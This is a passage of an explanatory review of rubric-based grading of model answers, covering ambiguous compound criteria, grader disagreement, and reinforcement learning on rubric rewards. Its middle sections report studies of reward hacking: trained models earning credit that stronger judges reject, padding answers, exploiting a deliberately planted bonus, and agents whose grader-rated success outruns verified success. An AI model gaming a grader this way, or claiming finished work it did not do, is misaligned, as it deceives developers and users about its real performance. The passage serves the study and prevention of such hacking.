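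HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has physician-written criteria and a widely copied grading prompt, which *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces. The prompt tells the grader to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer meets all of them, but the answer need not cover every item in a list that follows "such as", "for example" or "including". A criterion might require a warning that iron supplements can upset the digestive system, with nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples. An answer that mentions only cramps would pass, even though cramps aren't on the list.

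*NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on treating a throat cancer, has a similar exception. It also requires that the answer still satisfy the core clinical concept, and it fails vague or partial answers.

Under the HealthBench exception, graders treat the items in a list as examples, which isn't always what its writer meant. Suppose a criterion is "recommends urgent care for warning signs, including chest pain and fainting". An answer that mentions only breathlessness passes if the two listed signs are examples, but if they are binding it has missed two requirements, one of which could matter a great deal. In a request to an agent, "including" is often binding. A family that asks for a hotel with facilities including parking and a cot won't be satisfied with one that has only a pool and a gym, but a grader that applied the exception could pass that booking.

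Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found a borderline case when they adapted HealthBench for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. One criterion, worth 9 points, covered the emergency call for acute chest pain. Of 54 answers, 48 met it. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, but failed because they didn't give Japan's emergency number, 119. They left out part of the task only if the number itself was required. Physicians often disagree about such cases. Pairs of physicians judging independently agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51).

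Clearer wording can remove this doubt. Dixit and Hosseini note that HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, marks its lists with "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Without such labels, grammar is a poor guide to what a criterion requires. In another medical benchmark, LiveMedBench, 58.9% of criteria contain a conjunction such as "and" or "or", but Dixit and Hosseini's deliberately cautious software identified separable requirements in only 25.8%.

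### Clarifying a rubric without asking people

If graders disagree because a rubric is unclear, one remedy is to find the clauses they disagree on and rewrite them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this in October 2026 with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They used news summaries, HealthBench answers and chat replies, all of which people had already scored.

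Han and Kim had the five graders judge a fifth of the material on 75 sub-criteria, then ranked the sub-criteria by how often pairs of graders disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the 23 most disputed, using the graders' explanations and sometimes adding examples, without seeing the human scores. As a control, it also rewrote 23 other sub-criteria chosen at random. The graders then scored the remaining material under each version. The whole study took 129,770 requests.

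| Material | Agreement among graders, original → clarified | Agreement with people, original → clarified |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
| HealthBench answers | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| Chat replies | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among graders. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it works for more than two raters. The measure of agreement with people differs by row (macro-F1 for HealthBench, one of two kinds of rank correlation for the others), so changes are comparable only within a row.

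On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement was 0.074 higher than in the control, where the model rewrote random clauses, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the human experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three sets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

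Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model had no information about which interpretation the human annotators used. A rewrite could, for example, give "including" a clear but wrong meaning, and all five graders would then agree on the wrong standard. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small number of human labels to decide what those clauses mean.

The evidence has limits. Three of the five graders belonged to the same model family as the rewriter. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items. The summaries received scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence, which is a different task from deciding whether an agent met a deadline. But the explanation should still hold for agent tasks, because agreement among models doesn't establish what a user meant.

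### Fixing the standard before counting errors

Experts also disagree about the standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, so the disagreement isn't mainly between strict and lenient doctors. Most of the variation was specific to the case, which could reflect different readings of the criterion or simple mistakes.

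When a rubric doesn't settle how to judge an answer, a grader still has to choose an interpretation, and it may not disclose its choice. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined comparisons in which each answer was better on a different criterion and the rubric didn't rank the criteria. In 29.8% of these comparisons, GPT-6.1-Sol did not state the assumption behind its verdict. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a verdict in such cases shifts the authority to interpret the standard from people to the model.

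In an audit, the same verdicts can therefore produce different error rates. The 100 runs in the earlier example included 40 successes, 40 bad failures and 20 near misses, and the grader passed 10 of the near misses. Suppose 8 of the near misses failed only because they didn't use the platform the user had named, and the grader passed 5 of those 8.

| | Platform is binding | Platform is not binding |
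|---|---|---|
| True failures | 60 | 52 |
| Failures passed | 10 (16.7%) | 5 (9.6%) |
| True successes | 40 | 48 |
| Successes failed | 0 (0%) | 3 (6.3%) |

The grader's verdicts stay the same, but half of the apparent dropped clauses disappear and three correct rejections become errors. An auditor who decides case by case whether the platform mattered, after seeing the grader's output, can arrive at almost any figure in between. The auditor therefore has to decide which clauses are binding before counting errors.

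The person who sets the task is best placed to decide which requirements are binding, as in U-Define. Benchmark developers can do it on the user's behalf. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, arranges each rubric as a tree and labels every item as critical or non-critical in advance. If a critical item fails, the item above it scores zero. Otherwise, the non-critical items determine partial credit. Anthropic suggests checking the result by having two experts judge a task independently. If they reach different verdicts, the task needs rewriting.

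A grader can then excuse trivial faults without excusing a violation of a binding requirement. *Theoria* (2026), a system for checking mathematical reasoning, makes its graders list each objection to a step separately. A "pedantry filter" may overturn the rejection only if every objection is trivial. In the shoe order, a price rounded to the nearest dollar wouldn't fail the run, but a missed delivery deadline would, even if every other objection were trivial.

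## What happens when a model is trained on a grader that accepts partial satisfaction?

If a grader mistakenly passes incomplete answers, training a model on its verdicts makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the pass. In a benchmark, the same mistake would affect only the score.

### Rubric scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. When no program can check the answers, as with medical advice, a grader's rubric score can serve as the reward.

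The most detailed study of this kind of training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in May 2026. Their reward for an answer is

*R* = [Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)] / Σ |*w*ₖ|.

The first sum works like the weighted score that Raghavendra and colleagues used for patches, with *w*ₖ as the weight of criterion *k* and *g*ₖ as the grader's verdict (1 or 0). The second sum covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. All the weights in this study were positive, so the reward was the share of points that the grader awarded.

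The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generates a group of answers to each prompt, here 16. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reward measures what the grader credits, which is only a stand-in for how good the answer is. Researchers call it reward hacking when training keeps raising the reward while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. This can happen without the model intending it.

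### How half a criterion earns full credit

Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks about back pain, and one criterion is "advises the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and explains why it is risky with kidney disease". The advice takes one short sentence, but the explanation takes several and requires correct medical knowledge. Of the 16 answers, 8 contain neither part, 6 contain only the advice and 2 contain both. If the answers do equally well on every other criterion, their advantages are as follows.

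| Answer | Number | Grader that requires both parts | Grader that accepts the advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 8 | −0.38 | −1 |
| Advice only | 6 | −0.38 | +1 |
| Advice and explanation | 2 | +2.65 | +1 |

With the strict grader, training discourages the half-answers and strongly encourages the two complete ones. With the lenient grader, it encourages both kinds equally, and since there are three times as many half-answers, the model mostly learns to give the advice without the explanation. Once nearly every answer contains the advice, this criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, so nothing encourages the model to add the explanation. Training may even discourage the explanation if including it leaves less room to meet another criterion.

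### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed with it on 92.1% in both domains.

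Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared verdicts on the answers to 300 test prompts. They call a credit new if the training grader awards a criterion that it didn't award at the previous checkpoint, and incorrect if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ*J*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ,

where *N*ₖ is 1 for a new credit and *J*ₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion. If the grader newly awards criteria worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

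| Domain | Weak grader, start → end | Strong grader, range over training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly earned points were for criteria that no panel member considered met. With the strong grader, this share showed no upward trend. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the effect isn't limited to very small models.

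The rate can rise even if the model isn't finding more errors to exploit. It is a share of new credits, so it also rises when real improvement slows and the number of wrong credits stays the same. Real improvement did slow in the medical run with the weak grader. The panel's reward, which counts a criterion only if all three members accept it, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 but had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model still learned a good deal from the weak grader before the gains stopped.

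The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to measure how well the models agreed with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training grader about 80, and the weak one 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science. Since the strong grader agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, some of its 15–28% rate may be due to the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they require a unanimous rejection, but that is true only if unanimous rejections are reliable. The difference between the weak and strong graders is better supported than either rate alone, since the same panel judged both.

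### What the grader overlooked

The wrong credits can't be due to the instructions. Every grader's prompt included this instruction for criteria with several parts: "Only return true if all of the criteria are met." The prompt also made an exception for lists of examples, as HealthBench's does, but that exception applied to the panel as well.

To find out what went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each wrongly credited criterion, along with the training grader's explanation and the panel's three explanations. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano sorted the sentences into categories. The four runs produced 53,447 cases.

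| Category | What the grader accepted | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | One required clause without another | 32.9% |
| | Fewer items than required | 3.1% |
| Implicit treated as explicit | A claim that the answer never stated | 17.9% |
| | A claim without its required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |
| Imprecise checking | A related but different concept | 8.3% |
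| | The right topic without the specific claim | 21.1% |

The partial compound category makes up 36.0% of the errors. This doesn't mean that the grader passed 36% of partly met criteria. Calculating that rate would require the total number of compound criteria that the answers met only in part, including those the grader correctly rejected.

Models also did the labelling, and the boundaries between categories are blurred. One example in the fourth row is a recommendation that lacked the required explanation of why it was necessary. It has the same structure as the ibuprofen criterion and is a dropped clause by the definition used here. Including the fourth row raises the share to 52.6%. However, the prompt asked GPT-5.4 which "structural requirement" the grader had failed to enforce, and that wording may have steered it towards explanations about missing parts.

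The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. Training therefore produced more errors of the same kinds. If the model had learned to exploit compound criteria in particular, the share of errors involving those criteria should have grown.

Mahmoud and colleagues take the stable mix of errors as a sign that these are general limits of rubric grading, not weaknesses of one model. Two graders are weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI made both of them and the models that labelled the errors. But the mix suggests that a better grader of the same type makes fewer errors overall but still makes every kind.

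### Knowing when to stop

A weak grader does the most harm late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score their medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

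Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same pattern with newer models and a steeper fall. They trained Qwen3 models on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers every 20 training steps. Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% on science questions and fell to about 46% by step 600. On hard HealthBench questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

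When the two graders disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient. Late in the medical run, it gave credit on about 40% of all criteria where the stronger grader gave none, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1%. By then the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late science answer also hit the length limit, so some of the decline there may come from answers being cut off.

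A developer who watches only the training reward won't notice any of this, because that reward keeps rising until the end. Running three leading models at every checkpoint would reveal it but costs a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader at all. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then compute how probable the model finds each of those answers with and without the rubric:

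Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it), per token.

Δ is normally negative. The closer it is to zero, the more the model's answers without the rubric resemble those it would write with it. The comparison works because the rubric-guided answers are good even before training. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 on medical questions, about twice the most it earned without the rubric at any point in training with the weak grader.

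In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. These differences are small, and each setting had only one training run. Δ also doesn't identify which criteria the grader wrongly credits, so stopping at its peak can limit the damage but can't teach the model to satisfy the missing clause.

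### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

Even a grader that enforces every clause in a rubric can't enforce requirements the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained on the strong grader with the untrained model's answers. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel favoured the trained model when using the rubric and the untrained model when judging overall quality.

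| Quality, judged without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. Training raised the model's score on the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Under such a rubric, a model can earn points by adding content and loses almost none for padding.

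The judgements without a rubric weren't neutral about length either. Their prompt defined factual correctness by the number of false claims, with the lowest score for five or more, and instructed the judges to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long one with several errors. A longer answer makes more claims, so it contains more errors even if the same proportion of its claims are false. That seems to be roughly what happened here, since the number of false claims rose as answers met more of the criteria that reward content, but the proportion of claims that were false did not.

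The conflict was also much milder on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight penalises errors or unwanted content. With these rubrics, the judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner. So the 78.4% depends a good deal on machine-written rubrics and on a particular idea of a good answer. But the judges had reason to dislike answers that had nearly tripled in length. A stricter grader wouldn't have prevented that growth, because the rubrics contained little to penalise it.

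### Planting a bias on purpose

All of these comparisons depend on one model's verdict being better than another's. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by building the grader's error themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

*R* = clean score + 0.5 × *b*.

The clean score is an ordinary rubric grade from the model Qwen3.5-27B. The bonus *b* is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen superficial feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers know both parts of the reward, so they can see when training starts to optimize for the bonus.

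Qwen3-4B was trained on two sets of prompts, with four different bonuses for each. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The two exceptions were the run that rewarded blessing phrases in the instruction-following data and the run that rewarded a fixed format in the medical data, perhaps because the model seldom produced those features by chance.

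| Training data and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score (without the bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |
| Medical, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Medical, specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
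| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, the benchmark for the instruction runs, and 42.8 on HealthBench, the benchmark for the medical runs. In four of the six runs, training on the biased reward left the model scoring lower than before training.

An odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, good answers contained the rewarded feature more often than bad ones did. Features with higher ratios generally became dominant sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already strengthens such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the model has less to discover.

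CHERRL's experiments show that a known error in the reward can cause hacking, but they don't include a grader that accepts half of a compound criterion. Still, the odds ratios suggest that such a grader would be easy to exploit. An answer that meets a whole criterion also meets its easier half, so that half is bound to be common in good answers. This would fit the high exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues found at their first checkpoint, though nobody has tested the link.

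Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without access to the clean score. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six. This kind of search would probably have more trouble with dropped clauses, because a missing explanation leaves no conspicuous phrase to find.

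### Making the reward harder to exploit

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the grader as little to decide as possible. The paper trains Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model from Huawei's experiments, on questions about images. When a criterion has an exact target, such as a time or a position in the image, the grader only extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The grader isn't given the target or the image, so it can't fill in a value that the answer left out.

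Their rules also forbid reintroducing compound criteria through the extractor. A rubric may not use the extractor to decide whether an answer "correctly states" that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle, and then have the program check for a "yes". The model would again be judging two clauses at once, and the program would only record the result.

The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 abnormal responses written to earn unearned credit, 250 of each type. The table gives the share of unearned credit that the grader awarded.

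| Set-up | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader also sees the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Grader also sees the target | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check values | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was between 94.6% and 95.3% in every set-up, so testing only ordinary responses would have missed these differences. The responses in the first column are the closest to a dropped clause, because they contain reasoning, often including the right answer, but never commit to a final answer. Even the full method credited 11.5% of them.

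The method also changes how criteria combine into a reward. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if at least two are only half met. The rule therefore still tolerates one half-met essential criterion. In the ibuprofen case, an answer with only the advice could keep its reward if the grader gave it half credit and it fully met every other essential criterion.

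A rule this strict can also mean that a prompt has no effect on training. If every answer in a group misses an essential criterion, all the rewards are zero, so all the advantages are zero too.

Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. This comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the essential criteria.

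Yang and colleagues keep the grader fixed and vary the rubric. At each step they drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half raised the stronger grader's late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Peak scores hardly changed on medical questions and rose by about two points on science. Dropping criteria therefore mainly slows the later decline, and a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it on the medical data. The method also removes only whole criteria, so whenever the ibuprofen criterion is kept, the advice alone still earns full credit.

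A more direct remedy would be to split the criterion in two so that the explanation earns its own points.

### Agents trained on a grader's verdicts

The experiments so far concern written answers. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement for agents in *SeekJudge*. They trained agents on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, using several graders as the source of reward. OSWorld has a script for each task that checks the result. They ran this script alongside the grader on every training run to compare the two pass rates as training progressed.

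| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 25.6% |

The first two columns show changes in percentage points over 75 training steps, averaged over three groups of tasks, for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B. CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once and returns a yes or no. The share of runs it passed rose by 30.1 points, but the scripts confirmed only 5.1 points of that rise.

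CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the scripts' at the start of training and 17.7 points above it at the end. A developer who had checked CUAJudge only on the untrained agent would have worried that it was too strict. OS-Themis stayed stricter than the scripts throughout, but the agent trained on it gained no more than the one trained on CUAJudge, so avoiding reward hacking doesn't by itself produce a good agent.

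The scripts make mistakes too. In a check on another benchmark, people reviewed 71 runs on which scripts and a strong model disagreed, and agreed with the model on 48. Script errors could explain some of the 25-point discrepancy under CUAJudge, but only if the trained agent increasingly succeeded in ways that the scripts reject. The lower success on test tasks doesn't show whether this happened, because it was measured with the same scripts. With a different agent model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, training on CUAJudge gave slightly better results on test tasks than training on the scripts.

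Wan and colleagues report whole-run verdicts, so their figures don't show whether the unconfirmed passes were near misses. Other evidence makes it plausible that they were. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as graders on 1,019 human-labelled computer-use runs. Accepting an incomplete task made up two thirds of all the graders' errors and at least 48% of each grader's. But Sun and colleagues didn't train agents on these verdicts, and an incomplete task may lack a single requirement or most of them.

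They also found that removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the graders' verdicts, while changing which screenshots the graders received changed only 5% to 7%. If graders rely that heavily on the agent's account, training on their verdicts could reward an agent for confidently reporting that it finished the task, which is easier than completing the last step.

Some developers try to correct the reward for the grader's known error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use a small model that looks only at the final screenshot. They replace its verdict *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

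(*r* − *e*) / (1 − *e* − *m*),

where *e* is its false positive rate and *m* its false negative rate. With *e* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, a pass is worth 1.14 and a fail −0.29. Averaged over many runs, the corrected reward equals the true success rate. Agents trained on it succeeded on 5.1 percentage points more tasks, on average across three benchmarks, than agents trained on the raw verdicts.

However, the correction can't make up for a requirement the grader ignored. Every pass still earns 1.14, whether the agent met every requirement or all but one, and that is still more than any fail earns. The improvement must therefore come from the size of the updates, not from better recognition of failures. The correction would have no effect with GRPO, because standardising the rewards within a group cancels it. The formula also assumes that the error rates stay fixed during training, but CUAJudge's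 shift from too strict to too lenient suggests that they don't.

There is good evidence that when agents are trained on a model's grades, those grades can improve far more than the agents' actual performance. Nobody has yet measured how much of that gap comes from skipped requirements, or whether agents learn to skip the ones their grader misses.

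## What happens when a compound criterion is split into separately scored parts?

One way to fix the ibuprofen criterion is to score the advice and the explanation separately, as guides for rubric writers recommend for most criteria that contain an "and". But this also gives points to answers that include only one of the two, which would earn nothing if the grader enforced the original criterion.

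### The advice to write atomic criteria

An atomic criterion tests one requirement. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on training models with rubrics, gives the example of a compound criterion that a response should identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. Under its guidelines, this becomes two criteria, one for each fact.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental skills at once, has the same rule. It splits a criterion about the god of war into "identifies him as Ares" and "specifies that Ares is the son of Zeus and Hera". An answer that names only Zeus would still meet part of the second criterion, so the rule doesn't settle how far to split. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, allows a combined criterion if its parts only make sense together, as a latitude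 and longitude do.

Some evidence suggests that narrower criteria improve grading, though it doesn't concern conjunctions specifically. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a model break up any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, then discard new criteria that were redundant or favoured a weaker model's answers. They tested GPT-4o on choosing the better of two answers in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric, 66.8% with an ordinary rubric written after seeing sample answers, and 70.0% with the refined one. Giving less weight to overlapping criteria raised it to 73.3%. Breaking up and filtering the criteria together accounted for about three points of the total 17.7-point gain over using no rubric.

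### Half an answer, half the points

Suppose a criterion worth 10 points requires both A and B. Someone splits it into two criteria worth 5 points each, and the grader judges both correctly.

| Answer contains | One criterion, strict grader | One criterion, lenient grader | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When an answer includes A but not B, splitting the criterion halves the undeserved credit from a lenient grader, but adds 5 points from a strict grader who would have given none under the original criterion. In both cases, the separate scores make it easier to see that B is missing, but the answer fails only if another rule requires both items.

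Partial credit can still improve training. In the ibuprofen example, the lenient grader gave half-answers and complete answers the same advantage, +1. With two separately scored criteria, complete answers get +1.98, half-answers +0.54, and answers with neither part −0.90. Training still encourages half-answers at first, but less than complete ones. Once every answer contains the advice, those that also explain it still score higher than the others, so training continues to reward adding the explanation.

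Splitting a criterion also helps during training when no answer in a group is complete. A strict grader would give every answer zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group. If the parts are scored separately, answers that contain one part still score higher than answers that contain none. A developer could therefore reasonably use partial credit for training and a stricter rule for deciding whether a task is done.

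### Regrading the same answers

Dixit and Hosseini measured how splitting criteria affects scores on the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional. They replaced each criterion worth *P* points and containing *N* parts with *N* criteria worth *P*/*N* points each. They kept the answers, the grader and the rest of the rubric the same.

Researchers predicted that splitting a compound criterion would have opposite effects on two kinds of criteria. It should raise scores on "all of the following" criteria, which give no points for a partial answer, and lower scores on "at least one of the following" criteria, which give full points for a single item.

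As predicted, splitting criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on conversations with an "all of" criterion. It also lowered scores, as predicted, on those with an "at least one of" criterion, by 8.2 to 15.9 points depending on which model wrote the answers and which graded them. The largest fall came when GPT-5.4 graded answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Flash-Lite graded its own answers, scores fell by 8.4 points. For 52 of 219 "at least one of" criteria, the answer met exactly one part. Those answers earned full points before the split and only one part's share after it.

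The changes were smaller over the whole benchmark because many conversations contain neither kind of criterion. They were +2.7 points for "all of" criteria and −3.1 to −6.0 points for "at least one of" criteria. The two figures for "all of" criteria imply that only about one conversation in seven has such a criterion.

Splitting compound criteria didn't change which models did best. Dixit and Hosseini had two graders score the same six models on 512 conversations. With both kinds of criteria split, every model lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points, and their order stayed the same under both graders. When they added a seventh model, on a smaller set of 313 conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. On this benchmark, compound criteria therefore matter little to a developer who only wants to rank models, but they could change whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

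### What the gain implies about the grader

The 18.9-point gain suggests that the grader had often withheld credit for partly met "all of" criteria. Dixit and Hosseini don't draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows from the arithmetic. Suppose an answer meets one part of a two-part criterion. If the grader had rejected the original criterion, splitting adds *P*/2 points. If it had wrongly accepted it, splitting removes *P*/2. When the grader wrongly accepts a share *q* of such cases, the average change is

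(1 − *q*)*P*/2 − *qP*/2 = *P*(1 − 2*q*)/2.

Suppose a grader judges separate parts correctly, and let *q* be the share of partly met criteria that it accepts before they are split. Splitting two-part criteria then raises the average score only if *q* is below one half, so a gain means that the grader had rejected more than half of the partly met criteria. The threshold changes with the number of parts. For an answer that meets two parts out of three, splitting raises the average score if *q* is below two thirds.

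This fits the HealthBench prompt, which tells the grader to reject partial answers. But the gain is a net figure, so it can't show how many partial answers the grader passed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that partly met compound criteria made up about a third of wrong credits in training. The two results are compatible because a grader can reject most partial answers and still make many of its mistakes on the ones it accepts.

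Part of the gain could also come from the grader being more lenient with a short criterion than with a list. Dixit and Hosseini argue that a change in leniency would move both kinds of criteria in the same direction. One kind gained and the other lost, so leniency can't be the main explanation, but a small rise in it could still have added to the gain and reduced the loss.

They recommend that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate items and divide the points among them. They also acknowledge that the author may have intended "all of". If a physician would accept no fewer than three warning signs in an answer, the original score of zero was right, and the points gained by splitting are undeserved.

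### Why penalties reverse the sign

Some criteria deduct points for faults. Suppose a criterion deducts 6 points if an answer contains at least one of three dangerous pieces of advice. An answer that contains one of them loses all 6 points. If the criterion is split into three 2-point penalties, the same answer loses only 2, so its score rises. Splitting lowers that answer's score if the original criterion deducts points only when all three pieces of advice are present, because the answer loses nothing before the split and 2 points after it.

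The overall effect of splitting therefore depends on what share of a benchmark's compound criteria are penalties. On HealthBench Professional, 11% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, and splitting lowered scores. On MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 conversations about mental health, 53% are penalties, and splitting raised the scores of all four models under one grader, by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and of three of the four under a second grader. Only three of these eight changes were clearly distinguishable from zero, so the increase on MentalHealthBench is less certain than the decrease on HealthBench Professional.

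On a third medical benchmark, LiveMedBench, scores changed by less than one point even in the affected cases. Only about a tenth of its "at least one of" criteria were met by exactly one part, compared with nearly a quarter on HealthBench Professional, so fewer scores could change.

Splitting a penalty can weaken a rule that was meant to be absolute. If one piece of dangerous advice is enough to make an answer unacceptable, the answer should lose the full 6 points whether or not it also contains the other two.

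### Nine ways for a rubric to fail

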